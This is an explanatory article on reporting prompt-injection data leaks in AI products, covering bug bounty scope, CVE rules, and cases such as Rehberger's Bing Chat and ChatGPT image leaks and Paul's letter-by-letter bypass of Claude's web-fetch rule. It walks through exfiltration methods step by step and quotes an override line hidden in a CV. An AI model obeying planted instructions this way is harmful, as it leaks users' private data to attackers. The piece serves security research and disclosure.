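# Reporting Prompt-Injection Data Leaks: Bounty Scope, CVE Identifiers and Publication After Rejection

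## What the report describes and how disclosure normally works

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any web pages, emails or files it has to read as a single run of text. Anyone who can add words to that text can try to make the model treat them as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruiting software that uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction from a document it was only supposed to assess.

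This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system later reads. It differs from a jailbreak, where users themselves coax a model into producing content that its maker forbids, because here the user is the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and tried it on real products. They found that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing Chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. They listed many possible uses of the attack, including fraud and spreading malware. Researchers have since reported one of these uses, theft of the user's data, to many vendors.

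### How one leak works

The bug hunter Joseph Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, works through an imaginary application that lets people chat with their email. The leak takes four steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing a note for the AI. The note asks for an image to go with any summary of the inbox, and for the summary to include a login code.
2. Later, the victim asks the assistant to summarize the inbox. The application puts the emails into the model's context, meaning the text that the model works from when it answers. The victim's private messages and the attacker's note are now in the same place.
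3. The model follows the note. Under the summary it writes a line of Markdown, a simple formatting notation, that stands for an image. The address of this image is on the attacker's server, and the end of the address contains the summary, login code included.
4. The victim's browser sees an image to display and requests it. The request carries the full address, so the attacker only has to read the server's log.

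The victim doesn't have to click anything and may not notice the attack. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated the same thing on a live product in 2023. In the attack described in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the planted text was on a web page and could have been a reader's comment or an advertisement. It instructed Bing Chat to wait two conversation turns, then build an image address ending in a short encoded summary of the page and the chat, plus any passwords on the page. Rehberger's server received a secret from further down the page.

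### Why the channel is easier to close than the injection

Two separate things go wrong in that sequence, and they have very different remedies. The model follows a stranger's instructions, and the product then gives it a way to send data out, called the exfiltration channel.

Nobody has a reliable way to rule out the injection. Databases once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by passing data in a form that the database engine can never read as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly describes the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

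Models have become harder to fool, though. In a 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with its automatic screening of actions switched on. The software developer Simon Willison, who has written about these attacks since 2022, wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. One reason for caution is an attack by Rehberger, described in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The user only asked for a summary of a web page, and Claude Code ran hostile code in up to four out of five tries. The perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test is good evidence about the 72 prepared scenarios it used, but weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps inventing new ones.

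Channels are ordinary product features, and developers can restrict them with fixed rules that a cleverly worded prompt cannot bypass. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three stops the theft, and the outward channel is generally the easiest to give up. Thacker proposes a remedy for each of the main channels.

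An application can restrict the images it loads to a short list of permitted domains. Websites do this with a Content Security Policy, a setting that tells the browser which servers it may contact. The list needs maintenance because a permitted domain can expire and be registered by someone else. Willison recounted in September 2025 that this happened to Salesforce, which had such a policy for its AI agent. Researchers at Noma Security registered an expired domain on the list and received customers' sales leads on their own server.

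For outgoing email, the remedy is to make the user approve each message. OpenAI's Atlas browser agent is designed to ask before it sends one. This protection depends on people reading what they approve, and the evidence suggests that many don't read carefully. In a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in 2026, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command slipped in among routine requests. Exempting some messages from approval can also be risky. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval, but those messages could contain external images, so opening one could leak data through the image channel.

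For web requests, the application can refuse any address that the model has made up. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a page of developer documentation from early 2026, states that Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier searches or fetched pages, and warns that some risk remains. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this restriction. Paul built a website whose pages linked to further pages letter by letter, and told Claude that it had to spell out the user's name by following the links. Every address had appeared on a fetched page, so the rule allowed Claude to open it, and Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

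So a vendor can often close a channel, but may have to give up something users want. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed two weeks of Rehberger's daily reports on AI products and noticed that many flaws remained unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Most of these seemed to be flaws that couldn't be fixed without making the tool much less useful.

### The 2023 reports to OpenAI and Microsoft

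ChatGPT had the same image flaw as Bing Chat, and Rehberger reported it to both companies in early April 2023. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix. According to Rehberger's later account, it restricted image loading in Bing Chat in May. Microsoft notified him on June 15 that the fix was in place. From then on, Bing Chat could show images only from four of Microsoft's own Bing addresses.

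OpenAI had no bug bounty program (a scheme that pays for qualifying reports) when Rehberger wrote, so they corresponded by email. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger recalled "little traction or appetite to fix the problem". Later in 2023, after Anthropic had fixed the same leak in Claude, Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* gave OpenAI's answer as "won't fix", which means a vendor has decided to leave a reported behavior as it is. Rehberger also contacted OpenAI at least four times about related flaws in ChatGPT's plugins and got little response, according to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*.

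This account is Rehberger's and doesn't include OpenAI's reasoning. Silence would not have kept the technique secret, because another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had published a version for ChatGPT using a one-pixel image by April 14, 2023 (Willison, 2023). The disagreement was over whether vendors were responsible for fixing this kind of leak. Microsoft and Anthropic treated it as a security flaw, while OpenAI left it open for eight months.

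### OpenAI's later defenses

In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called url_safe. Before ChatGPT's web application displayed an image, it queried an OpenAI server to find out whether the image's address was safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* called this a step in the right direction but reported that the iPhone app did not have the check. On the web, Rehberger could still leak text slowly by giving each character its own image address; nine of the 36 letters and digits got through.

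A larger hole was that the check trusted a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone, including an attacker, can rent storage and read the access logs. Rehberger reported this in October 2024 and published it in August 2025, without the working attack text, after several requests for a status update went unanswered. By then the leak was more serious than in 2023. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* showed that it could expose a user's earlier conversations as well as the current one.

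OpenAI tightened the check around that time and explained the new design in January 2026, in the paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* and a shorter public summary, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. ChatGPT now checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web, rather than whether the website is trustworthy. Trusted sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list of them produces so many warnings that people stop reading them. OpenAI compiles the index without access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, and the agent may load it automatically. For any other address, the agent has to look for a different source or the user sees a warning before the page loads.

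Embrace The Red judged this a significant improvement but described a way around it. An attacker whose blog has at least 36 publicly indexed pages can assign one to each letter and digit, then have the agent spell out a secret by visiting the pages in order. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this trick too. Rehberger also worried that a company's own developers may not know about a defense or may forget to use it in a new feature.

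The defense covers the channel through which data leaks and is not claimed to prevent injection, which fits OpenAI's later description of its approach. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that the address check is there for attacks that do persuade the model. It also reproduces a 2025 attack email, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in testing.

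Users who want more protection can now turn on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, which limits browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off deep research and agent mode, among other restrictions. Even then, injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the setting but inferred that ChatGPT without it does not robustly withstand a determined attacker.

### The path from submission to publication

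Most security reports today go through coordinated disclosure, a more orderly process than Rehberger's emails followed. The researcher reports privately, and publication follows at a time agreed with the vendor or set by a deadline. The researcher submits the report through the vendor's vulnerability disclosure program, a published channel with rules for such reports. Some of these programs pay researchers.

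Many vendors hire a platform for triage, the first check on whether a report deserves further attention. At HackerOne, one of the largest platforms, an AI system usually looks at a new report within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*. It can forward the report, ask for more information or, if confident enough, close it. A human analyst then tries to validate what remains, and suggests a severity score and an award based on the vendor's price table. The vendor's team then reviews the report and can change both the severity and the outcome. But the platform can reject a report before anyone at the vendor has read it.

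A report can be closed even if it is correct, and the closing status indicates the kind of rejection. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, "not applicable" means that the report shows no valid, reproducible issue, and the researcher loses five reputation points. "Informative" carries no penalty and often means that the vendor has understood the risk and accepted it. Bugcrowd, a competing platform, has a similar status called "informational", which its *Assigning Submission Statuses* defines as reproducible but not going to be fixed.

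GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes how the company handles a vulnerability report. After HackerOne's triage, a GitLab security engineer validates the report again, copies it into the company's tracker and calculates the severity score that determines the bounty. Once GitLab's developers have fixed the problem, the company closes the report and may publish it after a 90-day wait.

The decision to assign a CVE ID can also fall outside this route. A CVE ID is a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track a single vulnerability. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organization authorized to issue these identifiers, decides whether to assign one. The CNA is often the vendor itself.

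Payment, a fix and a CVE ID are three separate decisions, and a researcher can get one without the others, though the same company makes all three when the vendor is also the CNA. In November 2023 Rehberger reported an image leak in Google's Colab, a tool for writing and running code in the browser. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it but paid nothing, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024). Anthropic also fixed the flaw behind Paul's letter-by-letter attack on Claude but paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. At Google, a panel sets rewards by the severity and impact of the underlying bug, so a report that triage marked as top priority may earn nothing. Willison's August 2025 survey of 15 reports lists a CVE ID beside only two, one for the code editor Cursor and one for GitHub Copilot.

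## Whether the report qualifies for a bounty

HackerOne and Bugcrowd host bounty programs, but each vendor sets its own scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts or rewards reports. The platforms mostly affect how a researcher labels a flaw. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, note that both platforms have added the security nonprofit OWASP's standard list of ten language-model risks to the categories researchers choose from. Bugcrowd's taxonomy also includes a suggested starting priority for each category, which gives triage staff a common first estimate of severity. A researcher can't tell from the category or the suggested priority whether a particular vendor will pay.

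### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. Their data run to August 2025. They found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The study's finding that prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time is based on only 14 mentions in policies, from a sample of 264 vendors. Ten of those mentions included injection reports and four excluded them, so at most ten vendors, under 4% of the sample, had expressly told researchers that they would consider one. Jailbreaks were in scope less often, in three of 11 mentions. But when policies described a flaw by its result, such as unauthorized access to data, it was in scope in all nine mentions. That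 is some reason to put the stolen data at the center of a report, although the study examined written policies and not decisions on actual reports.

The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- *Proactive* vendors (46) explain which AI reports they want and how to send them.
- *Silent* vendors (115) have a policy or a security contact but don't mention AI.
- *Restrictive* vendors (103) are the 96 without a channel plus seven that refuse AI reports outright.

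A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, a code editor, had no AI wording in its policy but patched a flaw that let an injection run code on the user's machine. The vendor profiles also go out of date quickly. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI and GitHub among the vendors that accepted AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel, but both now offer rewards for some injections.

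### What the large vendors pay for now

GitHub doesn't pay for a report showing only that hidden text can influence the output of Copilot, its coding assistant. It may pay if the injection has a concrete effect, such as exposing data from another customer or another repository (a project's store of code), or making Copilot act without a required confirmation. GitHub applies a similar rule to Copilot's coding agent, which works on an assigned task inside one repository. A report is ineligible if a stranger's text only steers the agent within that repository, but it can qualify if the agent reaches a secret or a network address outside it.

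OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, except in occasional private campaigns. The program differs considerably from the earlier OpenAI policy that Piao and colleagues quote, which held that model security issues are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

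Google also considers the effect on the victim. Under a 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an injection qualified if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account or assets, but a jailbreak in the researcher's own session didn't qualify. Google has since opened a separate program for AI products. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, one of the program's examples of a qualifying bug is an injection that summarizes someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker, which is almost the same as the leak Thacker imagined. SecurityWeek reports that the top reward for a bug that allows theft of sensitive data is $15,000 in flagship and standard products and $10,000 in others. The reward for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product can reach $20,000, before any bonus.

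Anthropic's wording is harder to apply to a leak. Its May 2026 policy limits the program to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code and excludes "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. An injection leak involves both code and model responses, because the model writes a bad response and the product's code then lets the data out. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic confirmed in October 2025 that data exfiltration flaws are in scope. But in March 2026 it closed Rehberger's report about Claude's memory tool as a safety issue and referred him to a separate email address. He never got a reply, according to Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*. A researcher writing to Anthropic should therefore show that data leaves the product, not just that the model follows an attacker's instructions.

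Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, offers $100 to $30,000 for flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. It pays $12,000 for information disclosure that Microsoft rates critical, $6,000 if important and $2,000 if moderate, and a tenth of these amounts if the report is incomplete. In a 2024 version of its severity guide, Microsoft rated an injection critical if it could steal another user's data without any action by the victim, and important if the victim had to click something. It classed an injection that only influenced the output as a content issue. Thacker's email leak is hard to place on this scale because the victim clicks nothing but does ask for a summary.

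Microsoft limited the bounty program for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, to participants in a hacking event and ran it from February 17 to March 18, 2026. Reports outside a particular program may still qualify under Microsoft's standard award policy.

### Russell's Copilot reports

Microsoft applied the requirement of harm to somebody else in a dispute with the security engineer John Russell. Russell reported that direct and indirect injection could reveal Copilot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives the model. He also found that Copilot would accept a forbidden type of file if he first encoded it as text, and that he could run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases and told him that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". Microsoft's reasons, as summarized by TecnetOne, were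 that the effects stayed within the user's own session and that Russell had not gained access to anyone's data or any extra privileges.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so Microsoft could not blame a limitation of all language models. That is a good argument that Microsoft could have built stricter checks, but it doesn't show that an attacker could use the gaps against another person, which Microsoft's criteria require. The criteria also explicitly exclude system prompt leaks. OWASP takes a similar view, treating exposure as a problem mainly when the prompt contains secrets or the product relies on it to enforce security. On the facts reported, Microsoft applied its published rules consistently. A report in which the hidden text had sent a colleague's files to Russell would have shown an attack on another person.

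### Thacker's argument about the real bug

Thacker thinks much of the trouble comes from calling these reports "prompt injection". He estimates that in about 95% of cases the injection is only a delivery mechanism, and the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do next. He used to treat injection as a vulnerability in itself.

Labelling a report "prompt injection" can cost researchers money. Thacker complains that program managers see the term in several reports and close the later ones as duplicates, even when they describe different bugs. The image, email and web-request leaks in his email application, for instance, each need a different fix. He recommends titles that identify the part that needs fixing, such as "Data Exfiltration via Dynamic Image Rendering".

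The number of bugs depends on what the vendor considers the cause. Anthropic pays a single bounty for multiple vulnerabilities with one underlying issue. All three leaks could share one payment if that issue is that the model follows instructions from untrusted sources, but they count as three bugs if it is the missing restriction on each channel. Thacker's approach of counting fixes seems fairer, but it won't always favor the researcher. A vendor that checks every outgoing web address in one place could reasonably treat the image leak and the web-request leak as the same bug.

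Thacker makes an exception for systems where the model's judgment is itself the protection, such as an AI that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write text into the logs may get it to ignore a real intrusion. Thacker would call the injection itself a vulnerability, because there is no channel to close and having a person check everything would defeat the purpose of the system. Google's 2025 rules could cover this case, since they accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions directly affecting victims. A program that treats all influence on output as a content issue would have more difficulty accepting it.

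### How well the vendors' reasons hold up

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for leaving AI flaws out of scope. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behavior expected, five mentioned poor reproducibility, four considered the risk low and two said that a patch was impossible.

**No discrete fix.** Google's abuse rules describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", so the company has to limit misuse of a feature instead of removing it. This is fair for the injection itself, since nobody can reliably rule it out, but much less persuasive for a leak through a channel that the vendor could restrict. OpenAI's program partly reflects this difference. It asks for "discrete remediation steps" when a flaw falls outside its listed categories, but does not require them for third-party injections that steal data.

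Some attacks, however, are hard to fix with a single change. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, reports that hidden instructions in a Word document made Microsoft 365 Copilot quietly alter a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished file, from which they could spread to the next document. Microsoft issued two fixes, but neither closed the underlying flaw. The harm is in the document the user asked for, so blocking outside images or web requests wouldn't prevent it. This case is closer to Thacker's log-screening exception than to an ordinary data leak.

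A language model can respond differently to the same text, and Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* acknowledges that its attack didn't succeed every time. Triage staff need to distinguish a working attack from a lucky result or from output describing an action that never happened. OpenAI's 50% threshold is at least clear enough for a researcher to test before submitting.

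OpenAI's threshold is a poor measure of danger. Suppose an injection works 20% of the time and the attacker can send ten emails that the assistant processes separately. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real attempts may not be independent, since a message that fails once may keep failing. Even so, an attack well below the threshold could be a serious risk to someone whose assistant reads every incoming email.

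**User approval.** GitHub treats Copilot's output as proposals for the user to accept or reject. If hidden text influences a suggestion and the user accepts it, the report is ineligible, but it can qualify if Copilot makes the change without the usual confirmation. Anthropic also holds users responsible for some consequences of letting Claude Code edit files automatically. Vendors need a rule like this, or they would have to pay for every bad suggestion that somebody accepted. But few people in the tester study described earlier refused a dangerous command, so approval is a weak safeguard against a well-disguised attack. The reasoning also doesn't apply to an image that loads without the user's approval.

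Cursor placed the responsibility even earlier, on users' choice of connectors. The security company Zenity showed that a customer's support ticket, which reached Cursor through a connector to the developer's issue tracker, could make Cursor steal an access token from the developer's code. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to review such connectors and use only ones that access trusted content. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, points out that this advice is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text into places that a developer trusts.

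**Issues already known.** Google released Antigravity, a code editor with AI agents, in November 2025. It built the editor on technology licensed from another company, Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five weaknesses, including data leaks through images and web requests that Windsurf had known about since at least May. According to Rehberger, Google began publishing a list of known issues after researchers had started to report them. Google listed data theft through the browser agent as ineligible for a reward and said it was working on fixes. Another researcher, known as P1njc70r, reported the image leak and said Google had marked it as intended behavior.

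Google can reasonably refuse to pay for information it already has, and a public list can save researchers time. But a list published after the first reports came too late to help the people who sent them. The label "intended behavior" is also hard to reconcile with a promise to fix similar problems. Rehberger considered the necessary changes relatively simple and guessed that the release had surprised Google's own security team.

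The list didn't rule out everything. According to *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), Google invited reports of commands that ran even though the user had turned off automatic execution. Pillar Security later found an injection that bypassed Antigravity's Secure Mode. CyberScoop reports that Google fixed the flaw within two months and paid a bounty. These decisions suggest that Google was willing to pay for attacks that defeated a protection, but not for demonstrations that a default setting lacked one.

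Anthropic said it didn't pay Paul because it already knew of the letter-by-letter leak. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Willison's account doesn't say when Anthropic found the leak. A dated internal record could confirm whether Anthropic knew first without revealing much else. Anthropic's policy pays for the first report received when there are duplicates, but doesn't mention flaws that its own staff find first. Even if Anthropic already knew, Paul's report may have had some value, since it showed that someone outside the company could find and use the flaw before it was fixed.

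Microsoft has an even broader exclusion, which lets it decline to reward whole categories of vulnerability for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Microsoft (2025) describes indirect injection as hard to mitigate and names data theft as one of its most widely demonstrated effects. Read literally, the exclusion could cover many of the leaks that Microsoft's severity guide rates as critical. Researchers can't tell from the published terms how often Microsoft uses the exclusion.

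### Rewriting one report

Suppose a researcher finds that a comment in a public project can make a coding assistant leak code from a user's private repository. She tests this with two of her own accounts and a fake password, so no real user's data is at risk. Her first draft of the report is accurate but too vague for the vendor to assess, so she makes the second more specific.

| Part of the report | First draft | Rewritten version |
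|---|---|---|
| Title | Prompt injection in the coding assistant | Private repository data leaks through automatic image loading |
| Channel | Not given | The browser loads an image from the attacker's server, with the password in its address |
| Boundary crossed | The assistant follows a stranger's instructions | Someone without access to the private repository receives a password stored there |
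| Success rate | Works most of the time | 16 of 20 new conversations with default settings |
| Fix | Make the model ignore malicious instructions | Block images from unapproved domains |

Under GitHub's rules, the first draft would be ineligible because it shows only that a stranger can influence the output. The rewritten version describes data crossing from one repository to another, which GitHub lists as a concrete impact. GitHub says such reports "may be eligible", so payment isn't certain. The researcher should also state that the user never approved the image, and check which product is affected, because flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor, are reported to Microsoft instead.

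If the same leak were in an OpenAI agent, the rewritten report would meet the main conditions of the Safety Bug Bounty, because the attack works through a third party's text, exposes a victim's sensitive information and succeeded in 16 of 20 trials (80%). Twenty trials make that rate fairly convincing, since an attack that really worked half the time would succeed 16 or more times in less than 1% of such tests. Twelve successes would still be above OpenAI's 50% threshold, but an attack that worked half the time would do at least that well in about a quarter of tests. Six successes would fall below the threshold, though GitHub's rules set no minimum rate.

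OpenAI doesn't require the researcher to propose a fix for this kind of attack, but a specific one would help triage staff distinguish her report from other prompt-injection reports. She would also need to explain how the image's address got past OpenAI's existing check on web addresses, since the company would probably have to fix that check.

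## Whether the flaw gets a CVE identifier

Even if a vendor pays for the report on the coding assistant, its users may never hear about the flaw. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID is the usual way to tell them. Each ID has a record that must identify at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw, and link to a public source.

GitLab's CVE-2024-3303 is a good example of how a CVE identifier helps users. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, describes a prompt injection that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). It lists the vulnerable versions, from 16.0 until the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Many organizations run GitLab on their own servers and have to install the fix themselves. A vulnerability scanner can compare their installed version with that list and alert them. Without a record,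 they depend on somebody reading the release notes.

A security team can't tell from a CVE identifier how urgent a flaw is. Ray Carney of Tenable made this point at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), adding that teams also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach it.

A missing CVE ID matters less when a product runs entirely on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can fix it for everyone at once. Customers may still want to know that their data was exposed before the fix. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security made public in June 2025, received the ID CVE-2025-32711 even though customers did not have to install a fix. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot send out data from the user's messages and files, much like the leak in Thacker's imaginary email application.

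### What the rules ask of a CNA

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on August 25, 2026. It defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also includes conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A leak of private email clearly harms confidentiality. An injection that only makes a summary misleading is harder to classify, and the rules recommend against counting behavior with no security impact as a vulnerability.

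Several rules deal with reasons that an AI vendor might give for refusing:

- Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology. The rule names artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples.
- Under rule 4.2.7, a CNA should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available.
- Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an ID.
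- Under rule 4.2.2.2, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk.

In these rules, "must" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Only one of the four is mandatory, the ban on refusing an ID because of the technology, and a vendor can satisfy it by having one other reason to refuse. The rules therefore favor an ID for most data leaks but don't force a reluctant vendor to assign one. The lack of a discrete fix is a defensible reason for keeping a report out of a bounty program, but a weak one for refusing an ID.

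The rules also address Thacker's question of how many bugs there are. CNAs should assign separate IDs to flaws that the vendor can fix independently, and a single ID if they are unsure whether the fixes are independent. The image, email and web-request leaks in Thacker's application would probably get three IDs, because closing one channel leaves the others open. The injection wouldn't get a fourth, because each leak needs both the injection and a channel, and the rules treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability.

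### Bypassing an imperfect defense

A vendor's best textual argument for refusing an identifier is rule 4.1.6, which recommends that CNAs not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. The rule makes sense for antivirus software, which can't catch everything. Giving an ID to every virus it misses would fill the CVE list with entries that nobody could act on. Training a model to refuse hidden instructions and filtering incoming text for attacks are also imperfect defenses, so the vendor can argue that an injection that gets past them shouldn't count as a vulnerability either.

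This is a good answer to a report showing only that some new wording gets past the filter, but a poor one to a data leak. An assistant that loads images from any server has a weakness separate from the filter. Similarly, a browser flaw that lets a virus take over a computer is still a flaw, whether or not the antivirus software should have caught the virus.

Rule 4.1.6 also makes exceptions when a technique is fundamentally ineffective or when the vendor's implementation of it has a specific vulnerability. OpenAI's url_safe check probably had such a vulnerability, because it trusted a cloud domain that attackers could also use.

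The CVE Program's own AI Working Group seems to take a similar view. According to the security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, the group's early conclusions are that an injection can get a CVE ID if it exposes personal data or produces another classic security weakness, but generally shouldn't if it is essentially a detection bypass.

A related objection is that CVE IDs are for software, not models. NVIDIA argues that IDs usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications around them. That position is reasonable, and it helps a researcher reporting a data leak, because the code that loads an image or sends an email belongs to the application.

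Rule 4.2.14 supports the same conclusion. It requires a separate ID for each product that is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, if that functionality can be used securely. Developers can use a model without letting it load arbitrary addresses, so each application that leaks data this way should arguably have its own ID.

### Guidance written for AI flaws

CVE IDs identify individual flaws. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies the kinds of mistakes behind them. The class for prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, according to the *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center.

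The class covers indirect injection as well as hostile prompts from users. CIRCL's *CWE-1427* also warns about outside sources, such as Wikipedia, that a product brings into the prompt. The existence of the class doesn't prove that a particular product is vulnerable, but it does make it hard to argue that prompt injection doesn't belong in the CVE system.

CNAs have assigned the class to GitLab's record and to an August 2026 record for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, which is listed in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. In Amazon's case, a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. The class has the same drawback as "prompt injection" in a report title, but a record may list several types or causes, so a CNA can add a class for data exposure.

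According to the CVE Board's October 2025 minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the AI Working Group had drafted more detailed guidance, a playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get IDs. Members of the Board, which approves the program's rules, were still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. The playbook does not appear to have come out since, and the August 2026 revision of the rules added nothing specific to prompt injection. A CNA therefore has to apply general rules, and two CNAs could reasonably disagree about the same report.

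### What happens after a refusal

The CNA whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an ID. If it declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public.

Under rule 4.2.1.2, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) loses the decision on a public flaw if it refuses to assign an ID, stays silent for 72 hours, or has announced in advance that it won't assign IDs. A Root, an organization that oversees a group of CNAs, must then determine whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. The other CNA may be a CNA of last resort, which covers products that no other CNA does.

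If a CNA decides that an unpublished flaw is not a vulnerability, rule 4.2.1.3 directs the researcher to the program's dispute procedure, with no 72-hour limit. If the CNA agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an ID, a requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope may assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. It is unclear from the wording whether an ordinary researcher can also ask a CNA of last resort.

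The 2026 revision also limits how far a vendor can tie CVE requests to its bounty terms. A CNA must offer a way to request an ID without conditions that restrict the work needed to assign it and publish the record. Otherwise it effectively gives up its right to decide first. A vendor that accepted requests only through a program with a strict confidentiality clause would probably lose that right.

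A refusal isn't always final. CVE Board minutes describe a case in which one CNA didn't initially consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but a second CNA disputed this and eventually published the CVE record.

How quickly an identifier will be assigned is less certain. At the July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described growing queues at CNAs of last resort as AI tools produce more reports. These CNAs also depend on overloaded vendors to check the findings. The rules allow a published record to carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and Board members disagreed in 2025 about whether a panel should settle such cases or the record should keep presenting both views.

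### Guan's three reports

Security engineer Aonan Guan reported leaks in three AI agents that work with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated tasks on a project. He found the first himself and tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Each agent read text that outsiders could write, and each could run commands with access to the project's secret keys. Guan writes, in an account reposted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), that the keys then left through GitHub itself, so the attacker didn't need a server.

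| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What leaked | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request (a proposed code change) | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini key | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A comment hidden inside an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 |

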